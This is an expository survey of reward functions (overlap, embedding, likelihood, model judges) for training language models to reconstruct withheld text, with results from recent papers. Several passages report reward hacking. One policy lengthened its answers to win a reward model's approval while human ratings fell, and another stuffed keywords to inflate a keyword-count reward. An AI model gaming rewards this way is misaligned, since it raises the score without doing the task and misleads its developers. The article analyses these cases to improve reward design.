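# Scoring a model's reconstruction of withheld text: word overlap, embeddings, likelihood and model judges

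## What does it mean to score an attempt at withheld text?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In a newer exercise, they hide a longer stretch of text, such as a whole sentence, and reward the model for writing a version that matches the original. Checking the match is trivial when the missing part is a number or a multiple-choice letter. It is hard with prose, because two sentences can contradict each other while sharing nearly every word, or agree while sharing hardly any. Researchers have tried several ways of scoring how close an attempt is to the original, and the choice affects what the model learns.

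The *withheld text* is the hidden passage, which many papers call the reference or reference answer. The *policy* is the model in training. Its *attempt* is what it writes in place of the withheld text, and its *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes beforehand. The *reward* is the number given to an attempt or a chain of thought.

### From a hidden sentence to a training update

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at Tencent built a full version of this exercise in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*. They collected web text, including encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and discussion threads, split it into sentences, and hid one sentence at a time. In one task the policy was given only the text before the gap, and in the other it was also given the sentence after the gap. They prompted the policy to reason step by step and then put its prediction between two markers, so that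 a program could extract it. A second language model compared each attempt with the original and returned 1 or 0. The policy made eight attempts at each hidden sentence. Nobody had to label anything, because the hidden sentence was the answer. Much of the method's appeal is that, in principle, any decent document can therefore serve as training material.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same documents to train the policy to give each token of the withheld text a high probability. The policy writes no attempt, so there is nothing to score, but the training target is the exact wording of the original. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own attempt and learns from how good it was, which requires a score.

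To turn rewards into learning, the Tencent group used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the policy samples a group of *G* outputs, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. Each output then gets an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's average μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

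Suppose four outputs earn 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. The average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Every token of an output, including its chain of thought, receives that output's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the first two outputs more probable and those of the last two less probable, with much larger changes for the first and last outputs. Clipping limits how much changing any one token's probability can improve the objective in a single update. Many versions also penalise the policy for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, though the Tencent group left that penalty out.

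The formula uses only the order and relative spacing of rewards for attempts at the same passage, not their absolute level. If the four rewards had been 0.535, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.465, the advantages would have been exactly the same. A score that barely separates the attempts can therefore produce advantages as large as one that separates them widely, even if the small gaps are mostly noise. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) notes this weakness for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

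### Content and wording

One invented example can carry most of what follows. Suppose someone hides this sentence in an account of a drug trial, and the policy makes three attempts at it:

- **Withheld text:** "The drug lowered blood pressure because it widened the arteries."
- **Attempt A:** "By dilating arteries, the medicine brought blood pressure down."
- **Attempt B:** "The drug raised blood pressure because it narrowed the arteries."
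- **Attempt C:** "The drug had an effect on the patients."

A is a true paraphrase. B makes the reverse claim, and C is vague.

A score can reward both content and surface. The *content* is the passage's claims that a drug changed blood pressure, that the change was downward, and that wider arteries were the cause. The *surface* is its wording, word order, length and tone. A keeps all of the content and little of the surface. B keeps eight of the ten words in their original places, but both the direction and the mechanism are wrong. C contains very little of the content, but nothing in it is false.

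A good score ranks A first and B no higher than C. C arguably deserves some credit for being compatible with the truth, though a user might reasonably want it to earn nothing. There is no similar reason to give B credit. If A scores 1 and the other two score 0, the advantages are about +1.4 for A and −0.7 for each of the others, so training makes the paraphrase more probable. If B gets the 1 instead, training makes the false sentence more probable and the correct one less probable.

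Someone who wants a model to write like a particular author may care about wording as much as claims. But if the goal is to teach a model to work out what a passage would say, scoring the attempt's wording is at best a rough substitute for scoring its content.

### Why an exact match is the wrong test

Exact matching gives 1 to an attempt identical to the withheld text and 0 to anything else. A, B and C all get 0, so their advantages are also zero, and training doesn't favor A, which is right, over B, which has things backwards.

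Sampling more attempts helps little. If the policy gave each of the ten words a probability of one half, it would reproduce the whole sentence about once in 1,024 tries, and a group of eight attempts would contain an exact match less than 1% of the time. The odds are far worse for longer passages. Even at a probability of 0.9 per token, which is very high for free prose, a 100-token passage would come out word for word only about three times in 100,000. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that exact matches to long free-form answers are so unlikely that a reward based on them gives almost no signal.

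Even with very short answers, exact matching can track form more than correctness. *SanSi* (2026) reports that training a question-answering model with one reward roughly doubled its average answer length, from 2.6 words to 5.5. Exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, but a grader that judged correctness accepted 37.5% of the answers, compared with 37.0% before training. Under another reward, the model added details such as the year in "Dr. Socrates (1935)", where it had previously written "Dr. Socrates". A full sentence of prose leaves much more room for harmless variation than these short factual answers.

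Some researchers keep the exact check and change the task. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), the policy puts masked segments of a document back in their places. Because the right order is known, a perfect arrangement earns 1, a valid but imperfect one earns the fraction of segments in the right place, and an invalid one earns 0. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, hide several consecutive steps of a solution or an explanation and have a language model write plausible but wrong alternatives, so the policy only has to pick the original from a list. They also looked at an open-ended form, in which the policy writes the missing steps and a judge model checks them. On their mathematics items, one heavily trained model failed every time on more than 83% of the examples, which left nothing to learn from. The failures came largely from the model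 solving the whole problem afresh and ignoring the gap, so the figure is limited as evidence about judging. Multiple choice avoids the difficulty, but the policy then practises only recognising a passage and never has to compose one.

### One valid answer among many

Exact matching fails partly because it is strict about words, but even a looser test faces the problem that more than one text could properly fill the gap. The trial report could have continued with a sentence about blood pressure falling within a week, or about two patients feeling dizzy. Either could be a sensible continuation, but neither means the same as the sentence about arteries, so both will score lower on any measure of closeness to the withheld text. Context after the gap narrows the possibilities, as does a passage in which each step follows logically from the last, but ordinary prose seldom leaves only one possible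 sentence.

The original may also be a poor model to copy. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) train models to write the next 128 tokens of a document. They argue that we should not expect an exact match with the document, or always want one, since it may be badly written, unsafe or untrue. Their judge model therefore compares the quality of several candidate continuations, including the original. This departs from reconstruction because the judge can rate another candidate above the original, so the reward depends on the judge's standards as well as on the text.

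For question answering, *SAGE-QA* (2026) treats several human answers to a question as alternatives, compares the model's answer with each one separately and keeps the best score. A passage withheld from a web page usually has no such alternatives. Somebody would have to write them, and using withheld text would then lose its main advantage, which is that the original passage already supplies the answer.

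A test of meaning can also be too strict about where the hidden text ends, which has nothing to do with whether the policy understood the passage. Li and colleagues at Tencent first required an attempt to express exactly the content of one hidden sentence. Some sentences held a single formula and others the whole solution to a subproblem, and the policy often wrote past the end of the hidden one, which the rule counted as a failure. The gains on later tests were limited. The group then showed the judge several of the following sentences and accepted any attempt that matched the beginning of that text, which worked better.

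### A score that people trust and a score that survives training

Researchers often check a score by having people rate a fixed set of texts and measuring how well the score agrees with their ratings. A score used in training has to meet a higher standard, because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the reward. If some feature other than quality raises it, GRPO will make that feature more common.

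*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. This condition is so strict that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that order policies differently can meet it only if one of them is constant. So one should assume that any practical score for prose can be hacked in principle, and ask how easily a policy will learn to hack it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more usable test, in which a policy has hacked the reward if it does worse on the true reward after training than the policy it started from. Its example is a traffic controller rewarded for average speed, which has cars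 block the highway on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway moves freely while everyone else waits.

Something similar happened with text in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO with groups of four to train a model to answer open-ended questions. One of the rewards came from a general-purpose reward model, a network trained on preference data that rates an answer without using a reference. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating from GPT-4, acting as an outside judge, rose from 3.59 for the untrained model to 3.99 for the trained one, while the average from human raters fell from 3.21 to 2.55. The trained model's answers averaged 710 words, against 194 before training, and the reward had risen mainly with length. If the human ratings stand for the true reward, this result meets the stricter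 test in *Correlated Proxies*. The raters were four of the paper's own authors working through 150 prompts, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap is large. GPT-4 and the human raters had broadly agreed about the other six models in the comparison, so a judge's agreement with people on some models does not guarantee agreement on a model trained this way.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set only partly predicts the quality of the policy it produces. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models, which they made by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data. Each model in turn served as the ground truth, while the others served as imperfect proxies for it. More accurate proxies tended to give better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the proxy picked the best of several finished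 responses and 0.61 when it was used to train the policy by reinforcement learning. Yet proxies of similar accuracy could yield quite different policies.

A likely reason is that training applies the score to texts that were not in the fixed set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's own outputs differ from those in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues tried building the test set from the policy's own responses, but this did not consistently improve the predictions. However, those responses came from the model before training, and the outputs that expose a weak score may appear only later. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also found that judges' agreement on a fixed test set poorly predicted how they performed as rewards. Some policies received ever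 higher scores from the training judge while a stronger judge's ratings fell.

### Four ways to compute the score

The scores in use fall into four families, which differ in what they need besides the withheld text.

An *overlap score*, such as BLEU or ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that the attempt and the withheld text share, using only the text itself. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) trains on scores of this kind and counts each distinct word sequence only once, so that repetition does not raise the score.

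*Embedding similarity* uses an encoder, a model that turns a text or its tokens into vectors, to measure how close the attempt's vectors are to those of the withheld text. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) rewards short continuations this way and compares the result with exact matching.

A *likelihood reward* measures the probability that the policy assigns to the withheld text after writing its chain of thought. It needs only the policy's own probabilities. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the policy does not have to write an attempt, so the reward applies only to the reasoning.

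A *semantic judge* is a second language model that compares the attempt with the withheld text and outputs whether, or how closely, their meanings match. The Tencent group's reward uses this kind of judge.

Direct comparisons rarely cover all four scoring methods. Li, Chang and colleagues trained the same base models on ROUGE, on an embedding score and on two learned scoring models, but not on a likelihood reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several likelihood rewards with supervised fine-tuning and exact matching, but didn't use an overlap score or a model judge as a training reward.

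## Does counting shared words reward more than copying?

An overlap score takes the least computation of any way to compare an attempt with the withheld text. It needs no second model and can be computed in a few milliseconds. In theory it is also the easiest score to game, because it ignores meaning. Training on overlap scores works better than their formulas suggest, but the results depend heavily on what the policy is writing and who wrote the text it has to match.

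### How BLEU and ROUGE-L count

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) was first used to grade machine translations. For each length *n* from one to four, it calculates the precision pₙ, the share of the attempt's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in the withheld text. A repeated n-gram counts only as many times as it occurs in the withheld text, a limit called clipping. If an attempt were just the word "the" ten times, clipping would lower its one-word precision against the drug-trial sentence from 10/10 to 2/10, because that sentence contains "the" twice.

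Precision alone would favour very short attempts made of safe words, so BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty. With *c* as the length of the attempt and *r* as the length of the withheld text:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

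ROUGE is a family of scores from research on summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has *L* words, then *L* divided by the length of the withheld text is the recall, and *L* divided by the length of the attempt is the precision. Their harmonic mean, F1, simplifies to:

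$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{|\text{attempt}| + |\text{withheld text}|}$$

The three attempts at the drug-trial sentence score as follows, ignoring punctuation and capitals. Plain BLEU gives A and C zero because only B shares a three-word run with the original. The last column therefore uses a common form of smoothing, which adds one to every match count and every total.

| Attempt | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L F1 | Smoothed BLEU |
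|---|---|---|---|
| A, true paraphrase | "the … blood pressure" (3 words) | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| B, reversed claim | everything except two verbs (8 words) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C, vague | "the drug … the" (3 words) | 0.33 | 0.18 |

B, the reversed claim, gets by far the highest score on both measures. Under ROUGE-L, B loses one matching word in ten for changing "lowered" to "raised", the same as it would for changing "the" to "a". The vague C scores slightly higher than the true paraphrase because it opens with "The drug", contains another "the" and is one word shorter. With ROUGE-L as the reward, GRPO would reinforce B almost exactly as if a judge had accepted only B.

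### An old idea with a bad name

Researchers were training translation systems to raise their BLEU scores long before today's language models. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) recount in *BLEUBERI* why this fell out of favour. Training was unstable because the reinforcement learning methods of the time estimated each update from a few noisy samples, and the trained systems often wrote worse text. Other studies found that BLEU and similar scores agreed poorly with people's ratings of translations, summaries, code and answers to questions. After that, few people wanted to use such a score to align a general-purpose assistant.

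### BLEU as the only reward

Chang and colleagues first checked BLEU against human preferences. They took about 900 instructions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses and choose the better one, and left out ties. Stronger language models wrote reference answers to the same instructions, and BLEU scored each response by its overlap with those references. With five references per instruction, the higher-scoring response was the users' choice 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer response matched users' choices 65.1% of the time, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters matched them 76.7% of the time. For a reward model with 27 billion parameters, the paper reports 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its detailed results, so BLEU trailed it by either 1.4 or 3.4 points.

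Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, it stayed above 72%. With one from a very small Qwen model, it fell to 60.9%, worse than judging by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the responses being compared. Across reference models, agreement fell as the gap in length grew (correlation −0.78). BLEU was weakest on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can be written in quite different ways.

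The group started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks. They kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's responses had the lowest BLEU, then ran GRPO for one pass with eight attempts per prompt. People wrote a little under half of the references, and language models wrote the rest. The Llama model first went through SFT on all 50,000 prompts, because the raw version could barely handle a chat prompt. The table gives average scores on four sets of instructions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

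| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random-reward row is an important control because other researchers had found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when rewarded at random. A gain under BLEU might therefore have had nothing to do with BLEU. Here, random rewards had almost no effect on the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one.

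BLEU came within 2.4 points of the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly beat it on Llama, but it did less well against SFT. Because one pass of SFT takes far fewer update steps than one pass of GRPO, the group also ran SFT for about nine passes to match GRPO's 1,250 steps. This longer SFT run beat BLEU on both Qwen models, by nearly four points on the smaller one, and tied with it on Llama. The group cautions that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. Still, SFT trains a model to imitate the exact wording of the same references, so these averages are little evidence that a model learns more from having its own attempts scored with BLEU than from imitation.

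BLEU has more of an advantage on other measurements. The group used VeriScore, which extracts the claims in a long answer and checks whether they are true. They found that the BLEU-trained 7B model was more accurate than the SFT and reward-model versions on two question sets and level with the reward-model version on a third. However, an answer can score well on VeriScore without addressing the question. Two annotators also did a blind comparison of the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions on 120 prompts. One rated the BLEU version at least as good 67.5% of the time and the other 52.5%. Those figures include ties, the annotators were co-authors, and they agreed with each other only moderately, so the result supports no more than rough parity.

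The policy didn't visibly learn to stuff its answers with words from the references. Its answers averaged 686 tokens, against 947 for one-pass SFT and 554 for the reward-model version, and contained less repetition than the SFT model's. The 3B version did begin 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contained the word, so copying can't explain the habit. The reward-model version overused "Sure!" in a similar way. The group suspects that GRPO amplified a slight tendency already present in Qwen.

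Smaller runs in the appendix, on the 1,000 hardest prompts, show how sensitive the method is to its inputs:

- **Prompt difficulty.** The hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3 and randomly chosen ones 40.7. The easiest gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model.
- **References.** The mixed human and model references gave 45.3, o4-mini's gave 42.9 and Claude's 42.4. Gemini's gave 34.6, almost no gain. Its references averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512, so it could rarely have matched one in full.
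- **Other scores.** With five references per prompt, BLEU gave 44.2, BERTScore (an embedding score) also gave 44.2, and a blend of BLEU and ROUGE-L gave 41.6. BLEU combined with the reward model gave 43.9 on the mixed references, no better than BLEU alone.
- **Reasoning first.** When the policy had to write a chain of thought before its answer, the average fell from 45.3 to 38.6.

The last result comes from ordinary instructions, where reasoning beforehand may not help much, so chains of thought may still help with reconstruction. But the result shows that rewarding overlap in the final text doesn't necessarily make the reasoning useful.

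### Why such a crude score can work

The running example is close to a worst case. It compares a near-copy with the wrong meaning to a true sentence in different words, and a policy may seldom produce such a pair. A modern language model already writes fluent, relevant answers. Among eight such answers to one prompt, the one that shares the most phrases with an excellent reference will often have the right names, figures and format. Chang and colleagues give the example of a request for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. A response with a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and another scored 0.10. Both scores are very low, but GRPO only compares attempts at the same prompt, so the gap is enough to favor the first response.

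Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms. Older systems lacked these advantages. Their attempts were often poor, so a shared phrase was weaker evidence of a good answer, and their references were whatever a dataset happened to contain.

When the withheld text is prose, the attempts will still be fluent, but the reference comes from a web page and may be eccentric or clumsy. The gap is also often a single sentence, so accidental matches matter more than they would in a 300-word answer, where dozens of phrases contribute to the score. In a ten-word sentence, one "the" can change the ranking, as it did for C. Longer text doesn't fix reversals, though, because a long answer that gets one claim backwards loses very little overlap.

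### Counting only the words that matter

One remedy is to count only the important words, so that "the" no longer counts as much as "lowered". *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RLVRR. Before training, a language model reads the reference, lists the points an answer must cover, and picks out short keywords for each point. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds the keywords in each attempt. For each point, it finds the longest common subsequence between the attempt's keywords and the reference's, then divides its length by that of the longer list. The content reward is the average over all points. The language model also writes small programs that check features such as length and formatting, and these produce a separate style reward. The final reward is the average of the two.

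Suppose the keywords for the drug-trial sentence were "lowered", "blood pressure", "widened" and "arteries". If all four belonged to one point, B would score 0.5 for matching two in the right order. A would score 0.25 because it matches two in the opposite order. C would score 0. If the language model split the sentence into two points, the effect on blood pressure and the mechanism, A and B would both score 0.5. Keyword matching removes the vague attempt's undeserved credit, but it still doesn't count "dilating" as a match for "widened" or penalize "narrowed" more than leaving the word out.

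Jiang and colleagues used the same 10,000 prompts for several rewards, including BLEU, a reward model, a language model that checked answers against a list of criteria, and RLPR, which uses the policy's own probability of the reference. Direct comparisons this broad are rare. On Qwen2.5-7B, the averages over five open-ended benchmarks were:

| Training on 10,000 prompts | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
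| GRPO, random reward | 12.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 31.6 |
| SFT | 36.3 |
| GRPO, RLPR | 36.7 |
| GRPO, model checking criteria | 37.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 37.3 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 39.8 |

RLVRR also beat SFT on 100,000 examples, which scored 38.5. BLEU did much worse here than in Chang and colleagues' experiments, falling well behind even SFT. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since Jiang and colleagues drew theirs at random and Chang and colleagues had found that BLEU did about five points better on the hardest prompts than on random ones. The benchmarks and the reward model also differed. BLEU therefore seems to need a favourable set-up to come close to a reward model.

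On the smaller 3B model, the full method averaged 31.1. Without the style reward the average fell to 28.3, and without the content reward it fell to 18.1. Choosing keywords at random, after dropping very common words, still gave 27.0. Replacing the subsequence calculation with the percentage of keywords present in the attempt lowered the average to 17.8, because the policy hacked the reward by writing extremely long answers that included as many keywords as possible. The original formula is harder to exploit this way because extra keyword matches lengthen the attempt's list. If the reference's list has three entries and the attempt's has six, the score for that point can't exceed one half.

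The same group looked for signs of copying by comparing the trained models' answers with the references. The SFT model had higher BLEU than the RLVRR model on training prompts, but slightly lower BLEU on new ones. Embedding similarity to the references fell from 0.85 on training prompts to 0.76 on new ones for the SFT model, and from 0.84 to 0.78 for the RLVRR model. The difference between the models is small, but it suggests that rewarding selected words leads to less memorisation of the training answers than predicting every token does.

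### Raising one score at the expense of another

If BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores all measured how good an answer was, training on any one of them should raise the others about equally. Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues at IBM tested this in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025). Their model took a recorded audiobook passage and answered a question about it in free text. They trained it separately on BLEU, three forms of ROUGE, and METEOR, an overlap score that also credits matching word stems and synonyms. The table shows some of the results.

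| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| SFT | 40.9 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | **44.9** | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 38.0 | **65.4** | 59.3 |
| GRPO, METEOR | 37.7 | 62.6 | **70.3** |

Every version beat the untrained model on all three measures, so the policy learned something general about the task. But each reward produced the best score on its own measure, usually with lower scores on others. Compared with BLEU training, ROUGE-L training scored about half a point higher on ROUGE-L but 7 points lower on BLEU and 9 lower on METEOR, falling below SFT on both BLEU and METEOR. Shorter answers would fit this pattern, since BLEU penalises brevity and METEOR gives more weight to recall than to precision.

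The group recommends BLEU because it had the best average across all the measures. However, nearly all of those measures are overlap scores, and no person or model judged whether the answers were correct. The experiment is better evidence that policies learn the quirks of a particular formula than that BLEU is the right one. It also means that a second overlap score is only a partial check on the first.

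### Program patches and solution steps

Overlap has had some of its clearest successes outside ordinary prose. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the public history of software projects. The model received a bug report and the relevant files, reasoned about them, and wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code). The withheld text was the patch that the project's developers had accepted. An attempt in the wrong format scored −1. Any other attempt received a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python tool, which finds the longest run that two sequences share, then searches for more shared runs on either side of it. If the shared runs contain *M* elements and the two sequences together contain *T*, the similarity is 2M/T. This measure closely resembles ROUGE-L, and it gives the same three scores when applied word by word to the drug-trial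 attempts.

The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with 500 patches sampled per problem and tests used to choose among them. Given the right files and a single attempt, it repaired 34.8%, compared with 29.6% for an SFT version and 5.4% for the original model. Much of the gap from the original was due to format, since only 12.2% of the original model's patches were in the right form. But format can't explain the five-point lead over the SFT version, which got the format right slightly more often.

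Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding only exact matches. This reward stayed near zero throughout training, so without partial credit the policy had little to learn from, and the resulting model was worse at repairs.

The skills carried over to some extent. The table compares the three models on tasks that the reinforcement learning never included.

| Test | Original | SFT | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
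| Writing functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format (MATH) | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

In the mathematics rows, a gain of 10.5 points under strict marking shrinks to 2.8 when the marking allows another common way of presenting the answer, so most of the gain came from following the expected format. The score on a test of using software libraries didn't change. The improvement in reasoning about programs is much larger, but SFT produced nearly all of it too.

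Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward measures whether text is similar, not whether it functions the same way, which may discourage the policy from finding a different fix that works just as well. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives some support to that concern. In its code-repair experiments, a language model's rating of how closely two patches agreed in meaning was a better reward than lexical similarity. Lexical scores below 0.5 were unreliable, while semantic scores remained useful even for patches far from the original.

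Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same Python tool to smaller pieces. They took solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and cut each solution into its numbered steps. The policy received the problem and the steps so far, reasoned privately, and then wrote the next step. The similarity score compared only that step with R1's, so the policy was free to reason in its own way. They also dropped prompts on which all the attempts scored almost alike. Without this filter, the average result was no better than the untrained model's.

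Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 24.6 on competition mathematics before training. Supervised fine-tuning on the full reasoning traces lowered this to 16.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers left it at 24.5, since the model seldom reached a correct answer to learn from. Rewarding similarity at each step raised the average to 27.6, and further training on final answers raised it to 28.3. Rewarding similarity to the whole solution gave 25.9, which suggests that the similarity reward works better with short targets in a fixed context than with long ones. The gains are modest, and two of the tests contain only 30 problems each, so one more correct solution raises the score on either test by more than three points.

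The group then trained a 7B coding model on 134,000 steps from records of a stronger model fixing software. When given the right files, the 7B model solved 14.8% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 5.8% before training. An SFT model built on the same base solved 8.4%, but it was trained on a different dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Overlap scores suit code and worked mathematics because the context determines much of the wording. A patch has to use the variable names already in the file, and the next line of algebra has to use the symbols in the last one. Engineers fixing the same bug will often change the same few lines, while writers making the same point in prose may have hardly a phrase in common.

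### When the policy has already seen the passage

Reconstruction is meant to make the policy work out what a passage would say, but the policy may be able to recall the passage instead if it was in the original training data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* uses this recall to detect what a model was trained on. The policy receives the first part of a document and writes the rest, and GRPO rewards overlap with the true ending. The researchers expected this training to draw out memorised text more readily than text that was not in the model's original training data.

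Training a model to reconstruct text increased the overlap between its output and text it had already seen. In one test, researchers mixed olympiad mathematics problems into a model's fine-tuning data. The longest common subsequence between the model's solutions and the true ones averaged 34 before the reconstruction training and 68 after it. For scientific papers in the pre-training data of the open model Olmo 3, the figure rose from 35 to as much as 60. The researchers then used the overlap to guess whether the model had seen a given document. For problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a seen problem scored higher than an unseen one 72.7% of the time before the reconstruction training and 85.9% of the time after it.

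Rewarding overlap with the true ending gives the policy information about that ending, even for a document it has never seen. To prevent the policy from learning the text this way, they compared each attempt with eight endings, the true one and seven from other documents, and rewarded the best match. A policy that remembers the true ending will tend to move towards it during training, but without that memory it may move towards any of the eight. They also reduced the reward for attempts much shorter or longer than the original, since their scores measure how much of the original an attempt covers, and a rambling attempt can cover a lot if it is long enough.

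The researchers compared three kinds of reward on the same detection task, without the decoy endings. Word overlap scored 81.3%, a model judge 78.8% and embedding similarity 76.9%, against 74.8% with no training. Overlap should have an advantage here because the task is to detect remembered wording, so its higher score is weak evidence about which reward best teaches content.

Language models have already been trained on web pages and public code, so a rising overlap reward on such documents could mean that the policy is getting better at inferring what comes next or at retrieving it. Wei and colleagues kept every project in SWE-bench out of their training data, which protects the test, but Llama's original training data may still have included some of the patches they withheld. A semantic judge would also give recalled text full marks, but it should give the same mark to A, the paraphrase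 a policy might reach by reasoning, whereas ROUGE-L gives a perfect copy 1 and the paraphrase 0.32. Overlap therefore pushes the policy towards recall wherever recall is possible. Withholding passages published after the policy's original training data ends would remove most of that incentive, and the score on such passages would show how much of the improvement came from memory.

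## Does embedding similarity capture what a text says?

Embedding similarity can give a paraphrase like A the credit it doesn't get from ROUGE-L. An encoder places texts with related meanings close together even when they share few words, so "medicine" can count as a near match for "drug". The reward then depends on which texts the encoder places close together. Published tests suggest that encoders are good at recognising a shared topic but much worse at detecting a changed fact.

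### One vector for the whole text

In the simpler construction, the encoder computes a vector for each token based on the token and its surrounding words, then reduces these to a single vector for the text. Some encoders average the token vectors, while others keep only the last one, which can draw on everything before it. The final vector has the same number of entries for a sentence as for a page. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested an encoder whose vectors have 320 entries.

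If *f* is the encoder, *y* the attempt and *y\** the withheld text, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(y, y^*) = \frac{f(y) \cdot f(y^*)}{\|f(y)\| \, \|f(y^*)\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The vectors' lengths don't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, score 1.

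An encoder's training determines what the direction of an embedding means. Many encoders learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its translation. Training raises the cosine similarity of each pair above that of mismatched texts in the same batch. Mismatched texts are usually about different topics, so an encoder can do well by recognising topics and seldom has to encode who did what to whom.

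### Matching token by token

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) keeps the token vectors separate. In the paper's example of what overlap scores get wrong, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first repeats more of the reference's words.

BERTScore pairs each token of the withheld text with the most similar token in the attempt, and averages these best cosines to get a recall. It does the same from the attempt's side to get a precision, then combines the two. With *u*₁ to *u*ₘ as the token vectors of the withheld text, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ as those of the attempt, and all of them scaled to length 1:

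$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} \max_{j} \, (u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j} \max_{i} \, (u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the withheld text has three tokens whose best matches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, recall is their average, 0.80. If the attempt has two tokens whose best matches score 0.9 and 0.8, precision is their average, 0.85, and F1 is about 0.82. Several tokens can match the same token in the other text, and word order affects the score only by changing the token vectors. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence than common ones.

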